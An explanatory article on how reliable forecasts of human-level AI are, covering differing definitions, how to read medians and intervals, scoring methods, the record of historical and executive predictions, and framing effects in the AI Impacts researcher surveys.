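# How Reliable Are Forecasts of Human-Level AI, and Do They Help Anyone Decide?

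## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that a given level of artificial intelligence will exist by given years. The level that draws the most interest is AI that matches people at most or all of their work. AI researchers have offered dates for it in surveys, company executives in interviews and essays, hobbyists on forecasting websites, and modellers by projecting trends in computing power. The dates now in circulation range from next year to the twenty-second century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is moving, and partly because forecasters are dating different events or reducing the same broad uncertainty to different single numbers.

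### Names for the event

The most common name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. It has no standard definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions. One of the looser ones, used in OpenAI's charter, is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Stricter ones require AI that matches the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task, or that can automate almost all AI research.

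Survey researchers have tried to define human-level AI more precisely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. They asked most of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on full automation of labour by 2116, though the wording of the questions may explain much of this gap.

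Even specialists can misread these terms. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions rule out that reading, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents shared it. The meaning of HLMI has also changed. In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their median respondent gave even odds of such machines by 2040–2050. "Most professions" is a much lower bar than "every task", so the two surveys' HLMI dates do not belong on one trend line.

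Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which must rival those of the industrial revolution. AI could in principle have such effects without matching people at everything. If it did match them, the effects might still take years to appear.

Some forecasts concern much narrower events than these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median of 2028. A system could pass that mark in programming and still fail at most other work, so neither year is a forecast for AGI.

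The table below lists some other dates. Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, Ege Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI, and Toby Ord is a philosopher who reports their dates alongside his own in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Year by which it is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | 2027 |
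| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | First "general" AI system | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
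| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Metaculus users and AI researchers may disagree sharply, but the right-hand column isn't evidence that they do, even though it gives that impression when read alone.

### Capability, deployment and social change

A forecaster who has defined human-level AI must also say which stage of its arrival the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses and the public adopt it in products and routine work. Last, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists usually date the first stage and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs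 until 2045 may both be right.

The delay between stages is also uncertain. American manufacturing got its sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a capable enough AI might help with its own roll-out. But the ChatGPT figure counts people trying a chatbot, and a firm takes longer to rebuild its operations around AI.

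Some writers care about other endpoints. The blogger TheZvi lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before most people notice any effect on the economy.

Forecasts also depend on conditions, which forecasters do not always state. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming no such delays. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who accepts all of the group's technical judgements but expects governments to slow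 AI down should therefore expect later dates than the group's.

### Medians, modes and intervals

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is 50% likely to have arrived. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 10% likely to the year by which they think it is 90% likely, which leaves a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

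In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that the most likely year (the mode) was 2028, though Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. These dates are far apart because the distribution is skewed. It rises steeply to its peak and then declines over decades, as one would expect for an event that cannot happen earlier than now but could happen very late.

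Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. On these numbers, even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, allowed a 37% chance that the AI in question would not exist by January 2033.

Suppose someone reports only the median of Kokotajlo's distribution, which is four years from early 2026. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like "between three and five years". They would miss the one-in-ten chance of arrival within about a year and the one-in-ten chance of a wait beyond 25 years, which call for quite different preparations. They would also think Kokotajlo had been refuted if 2030 passed without the event, although he had thought that outcome about as likely as not. Ord imagines a policymaker giving the summary he prefers,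 that the event could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. He grants that saying "no idea" understates how much information the distribution contains.

Confusing the summary figures can also make a forecaster's change of mind look larger than it was, or suggest one that never happened. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo's group had moved its forecast to a later date. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared an old mode with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026.

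Forecasts this wide are common. According to Forethought, every leading estimate that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord's own interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely, they may hold the same wide distribution and be emphasizing different parts of it.

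The early-2026 distribution is a useful illustration, but Kokotajlo no longer believes it. By April, the group's medians for this level of AI had moved about a year and a half earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65% if nobody deliberately slows development (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The early-2026 distribution had given less than 27% for the same period.

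### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters have standard ways to grade probabilities once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

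If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens, the errors are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Despite the large error on the second event, this is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by giving every event 50%.

Three questions are far too few to judge calibration, which requires dozens of forecasts at each level of confidence. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. If half the events on a long list happen, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. Another forecaster might give some of those events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second happen, this forecaster is just as well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09.

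The same arithmetic can score a timeline forecast one year at a time. Kokotajlo's 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would score about 0.07 if the AI had not arrived by then and 0.53 if it had. Neither score would reveal much about his skill as a forecaster, because events with a 27% chance often happen. Scoring his forecasts for 2029, 2030 and later years as well adds less information than it seems to, since all those scores depend on one arrival date.

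No one can yet point to an agreed arrival of human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate on. Even experts therefore have no track record at this particular task, and their reliability can only be judged indirectly. One way is to check how forecasters did on earlier milestones, such as scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI), although skill at forecasting two years ahead may not carry over to twenty. Another is to check for consistency. If people give very different dates for nearly the same event, something is wrong, but people who agree with themselves and each other may still share a mistake. A third way is to examine a model's assumptions and see how far its date moves when one of them changes.

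### Whether AGI is already here

Some people say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. Four faculty members at the University of California San Diego took this position in a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They come from the humanities, the social sciences and data science, according to Erika Johnson, reporting for the university. In September, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. Huang had already said so in March, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* (2026), when an interviewer proposed as the test an AI that could build and run a billion-dollar company.

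Both executives have products to sell, and neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes that point and adds that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results show why it is hard to agree on one. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The Hornet reports that Brockman himself called the term a "gray, fuzzy thing".

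Researchers also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Musser interviewed several for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, answers that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data and computing power. Another pioneer, Ben Goertzel, has used Astra and finds it faster than he is but lacking a creative spark. Much of this disagreement is about what the term requires. Agüera y Arcas is asking about breadth and Bach about efficiency in learning, and a machine can have broad abilities without learning efficiently.

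Ord would set the bar for AGI slightly higher than the *Nature* article does, but he thinks the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for when they will be inside it, but once the mist thickens around them, they cannot identify the step at which they entered. A bare prediction of "AGI by 2026" now has the same problem. A judge can mark it right or wrong by choosing a definition, so it cannot be used to grade the forecaster. Forecasts of HLMI, full automation of labour or a doubling in the pace of technological progress suffer less from this problem, because someone who accepts Huang's use of the word "AGI" can still ask when any of those will come.

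## Dated predictions by individuals since the 1950s

Anyone can now check the oldest dated predictions of machine intelligence, because their deadlines passed decades ago. Several of the most famous were badly wrong, and later writers have not always quoted them accurately.

### The famous early predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four ten-year predictions in a 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. They predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music in which critics found "considerable aesthetic value". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative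 statements" about the characteristics of computer programs. The 2020 quotation leaves out that final qualification, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein include, and without it the prediction seems almost certain to come true.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the 1967 deadline. The music prediction is harder to grade, since Simon did not say how many critics had to approve, and he mentioned in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange, he still called the exercise "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again, although the chess prediction was successful only if one ignores the deadline.

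Simon's other well-known line is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed on either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon wrote in the next sentence that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This defence is weaker than it looks, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them. But the context shows that Simon was not predicting the end of human work. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the 1960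 essay's picture of how people and machines would divide work had held up remarkably well.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the whole problem of building AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s and the prediction was wrong. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making a bolder prediction, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but the quotation may not be genuine. Minsky denied having said it. The article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald", and a colleague who had spent time with the journalist, Brad Darrach, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

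I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in stating a margin of error. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for "when all this will come to pass", meaning a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, which people would educate and then ask to design a better machine. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed everyone intellectually in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 16 years later in eight years, and the last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

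### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser asked whether this record was a reason to discount current forecasts. He read several histories of the field and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Even then, most publications on AI did not mention how fast the field would advance. Simon and Minsky may have been typical of AI researchers, or more cautious colleagues may have had less reason to write about the pace of progress.

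Some cautious views are also on record. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy argued for optimism, but John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near the field in 1972, 42% expected adult-level machine intelligence to take more than 50 years, and 27% expected it within 20.

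The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study spent mostly talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he cannot test this without hindsight.

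The boom of the early 1980s is a poor example of failed predictions of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The largest collection of predictions contains only three by individuals about human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against overclaiming. The record consists mostly of a burst of confident predictions from a few prominent people, followed by two decades in which hardly anyone named a date.

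### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the best-known study of such predictions in bulk. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

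Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the 50% year if the predictor gave one, the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the median expert's answer if the source was a group. When someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range starting now or a single date thirty years away.

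The predicted dates were scattered, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many individual predictions must be far off, because two dates fifty years apart cannot both be close to the truth. The middle of the distribution could still be informative.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old saying that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. An honest forecaster can produce this pattern. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it has not already arrived, will always have a median about 20 years away. A more cynical explanation is that predictors choose a date close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers.

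Some also suspect that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had compared the dates people predicted for uploading minds into computers with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched, but nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the expected death. If the law held for human-level AI, older people would also expect a much shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is -0.017, practically zero.

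### The corrections

The study's claim that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, noticed in 2016 that the data contained no column for expertise. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not.

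Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. AGI researchers placed AGI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. These differences do not show that any group is more accurate, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but kept the wider conclusion that experts predict AI badly. He cited the disagreement among them, the predictions that had already failed, and psychological research showing that people develop good judgement on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Nobody gets quick feedback on the date of human-level AI. These points are sound, but they are better reasons to doubt any one person's date than to think the dates are too early.

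In the 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions might well share the flaws of the fifteen whose dates had already passed, because those fifteen resembled the full set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a selection effect that makes this argument fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2010 every ten-year prediction would have failed, but only the oldest of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even if people's habits never changed. If the timelines are similar, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

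AI Impacts also cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed survey results, duplicates and predictions that were not about general AI, and added some missing ones, leaving 65. In half of the usable predictions, AI became more likely than not by 2037. People writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits. The exception was six predictions from before 1980, which all put AI less than 30 years away, the median wait for the whole set. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1.6%, the same as six heads in six coin tosses. So early predictors, at least those who published dates, were more optimistic than later ones.

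AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found only two of the alleged biases both plausible and substantial. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, which could make the median prediction among people in the field about two decades too early. People who predict exciting, near dates are also more likely to publish them, which might make published predictions up to another decade too early. In a rough comparison, surveys gave dates about ten years later than public statements by similar people.

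Even the cleaned collection is a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the institute that paid for the search. Searchers who knew more machine-learning researchers might have collected predictions with quite different dates.

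The people in the collection also weren't always predicting the same event. When Kruel asked about machines roughly as good as humans, Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever their abilities. Nils Nilsson instead answered when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. A spreadsheet that records only a year for each answer doesn't show this difference.

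### What company leaders have said since 2024

The best-known recent predictions come from people who run AI companies. The blogger jessicata collects AI predictions every year and grades those whose deadlines have passed. The table quotes six predictions that have attracted attention.

| Source and year | Prediction | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
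| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False on the most natural readings |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything", by "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Under four weeks left |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", "quite likely" in two to three years | Around the start of 2028 | Not yet due |
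| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Not yet due, and no definition |

Amodei's claim about code has caused the most argument, because he did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure it. jessicata rejects counting lines, since a trivial script could produce most of the world's code overnight, and looks at the code that large technology companies adopt. By that measure, the prediction was false in September 2025. One of the blog's readers checked the transcript and found that Amodei was talking about jobs, which suggests that he meant economically useful code. Another linked to an assessment that AI was writing less than 90% of the code even at Anthropic, and even when counted by lines. The share could be higher at other companies, since AI may write more of the code in routine business software than in frontier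 research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the trend but expected it to happen too soon.

Anthropic's forecast is more specific than most. It describes systems that can work on their own for days or weeks, with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". Another of jessicata's readers notes that this is less than it sounds, because a system could match what a prizewinner does in a week and still be unable to make a discovery that takes years. Whoever grades the forecast in 2027 will also have to decide what "most disciplines" requires.

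Predictors who say "probably" or "quite likely" are also hard to prove wrong, since a single miss is compatible with both. A miss would contradict Musk's "for sure", and if that phrase means 100%, the miss would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is easier to score, though he too would need to say what counts as AGI.

Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated progress. As jessicata acknowledges, this is weaker evidence of general overconfidence than it seems, because people who expect little progress seldom make memorable predictions. One exception was the critic Gary Marcus, who correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of an agreed list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

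### Predictions that were too pessimistic

Simon's most famous miss was an overly optimistic forecast about chess, but other chess forecasts were too pessimistic. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human champion. According to MIRI, one person correctly said 1997 and 13 gave dates between 1992 and 1995. Another 28 gave later dates, 11 of them 2010 or beyond, and one person said never. About two-thirds were therefore too pessimistic, even though they were close to the technology and the event was only eight years away. Forecasters who extended the steady improvement in chess programs, as Kurzweil did in 1990, got the year almost exactly right.

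Pessimists have also been wrong about language models. In a 2023 post, jessicata described a puzzle that asked for a list of 20 words with a set number of immediate repetitions, and expected that by 2025 models would still fail at some similarly simple puzzle. Models later solved the one in the post, and jessicata acknowledged underestimating them, particularly those trained to reason before answering.

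The most impressive individual forecast of recent AI progress is probably Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story published in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo started from the technology of the day, wrote a plausible account of the next year, and continued from there. He later used the same method for *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) reviewed the results of the 2021 forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

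Kokotajlo foresaw the excitement over chatbots in 2023 and training runs costing over $100 million. He also foresaw that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. He expected systems of cooperating AI agents, and AI assistants arriving in 2026. He predicted a fight between the United States and China over chip exports, but dated it to 2024, two years too late. He also underestimated adoption, predicting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when the actual number had passed a billion.

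Kokotajlo's predictions about chip manufacturing and politics were less accurate. He thought new chip plants would ease the shortage by 2024, but they fell behind schedule and the shortage grew. He also expected floods of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for rival ideologies. He mostly concedes that he was wrong about this, though he says the effect of propaganda is hard to measure. He correctly predicted that AI agents would arrive, but not how developers would train them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web-research problems instead.

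This is a strong record for a five-year forecast, but Kokotajlo graded it himself, and some of his claims were too vague to grade with confidence. He says he was partly lucky to get the exact years right. Readers also know about the essay because it turned out well. Other scenarios from 2021 may have been reasoned just as carefully but proved wrong, and those would have received little attention.

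To avoid selecting predictions by fame, a grader needs a complete list made in advance. The State of AI Report (2026), an investor-run annual review, keeps one. It counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions. Its own staff do the grading, and most of the predictions concern events within a year, such as a company takeover or a benchmark result, so the score is weak evidence of anyone's ability to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

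A list is even more useful if it includes probabilities. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics. It gives AI an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing each harder one. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

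## Surveys of AI researchers

Collections of individual predictions contain only what people chose to publish. Survey organisers choose whom to ask before anyone has named a date, so they also invite researchers who would not otherwise make a prediction. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

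### The four rounds

In each round, AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. It used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and extended the list to five conferences and a journal in 2023. The questions have hardly changed. Respondents forecast when AI will be able to perform particular tasks, such as folding laundry, and particular occupations, such as truck driving. Some then forecast HLMI, which is about tasks, and others forecast full automation of labour, which is about occupations. Each person receives only part of the questionnaire, to keep it short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation.

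| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI 50% likely by | Full automation 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old at publication, a long time in this field.

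Portfolio also points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between the first round and the last. Eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between the rounds. The other 19 are a shift to an earlier forecast date, and nearly all of that shift happened after 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, which could be mistaken for a similar shift, although the forecast date had hardly moved.

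The full-automation date has been much less steady. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. The full-automation date then moved 48 years earlier in a single year. Grace and colleagues compared only the respondents who had answered in the same format and found that chance differences between the two samples probably could not explain this shift (p = 0.005). However, the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Forecasts for tasks expected within a decade have less room to move than a date in the next century, but it is hard to imagine what researchers could have learned in a year that brought the automation of every job 48 years closer and a typical task only one year closer. More likely, few of them had a firm view about the distant date in either year.

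### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts randomly assigned the survey's respondents to one of two question formats. Half named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion could describe the same probability curve in either format. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, a big difference between their answers must come from the format itself.

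In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports the raw answers from the 2023 round, which depended on the question format. The median respondent asked to name a year thought HLMI was 50% likely within 20 years. The median respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, twice as long.

The same thing happened with an ordinary job, retail sales. Half of the people who gave probabilities thought there was at most a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. But about 85% of the people who named years thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

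When Grace and colleagues converted the HLMI answers into curves, they got a 50% date of 2040 from respondents who named years and 2057 from those who gave probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

This problem affects comparisons between survey rounds less, because AI Impacts used both formats each time. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 forecast. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected HLMI sooner than those in 2022, whichever format one prefers, but how soon they expected it is much less clear.

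### Tasks or occupations

The other change of wording had an even larger effect. In 2023 the date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for HLMI, although the two events are nearly the same. In the raw answers, among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. Among people who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation.

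The forecasts for HLMI and full automation are also inconsistent with each other. Most people would say that an occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same is true of every occupation, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But in the 2023 results, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while full automation has only about a 20% chance by 2051.

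Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less strange than it is because they compare full automation with Müller and Bostrom's older, much less demanding definition of HLMI.

This experiment is harder to interpret than the one on years and probabilities because the two groups' questions differed in several ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, similar to their own. People may find it easier to think of obstacles to automating work they know well, and this could have led them to give later dates for full automation. Some may also have pictured robots when they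 read "occupations" and only software when they read "tasks", or may have allowed time for adoption despite the instructions.

Grace and colleagues do not know which of these explanations is right, but each is a reason not to take the dates literally. If respondents were thinking about adoption, 2116 is not a forecast of the event they were asked about. If they understood both questions as intended, a few sentences of preparation were enough to move their answers by most of a century, and there is no reason to think that their answers to the HLMI question were the more accurate ones. A larger sample cannot correct for a misleading question, and people may answer a simpler question with less thought, so the HLMI question's simplicity and larger number of respondents are weak reasons to prefer 2047.

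The gap has at least been shrinking. It was 104 years in 2022 and 56 in 2024.

### Turning the answers into one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, a 50% chance in 20 and a 90% chance in 50. To turn these into a single date, AI Impacts first fits each person's points with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. It then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%.

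The date when the average forecast reaches 50% can be far from what a typical respondent thinks. If three researchers give HLMI a 2%, a 10% and a 90% chance by some year, the average is 34% but the median is 10%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first round, respondents who were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation gave a median answer of 100 years, or 2116. The published curve, which also included respondents who were asked for probabilities, reached 50% in 2138.

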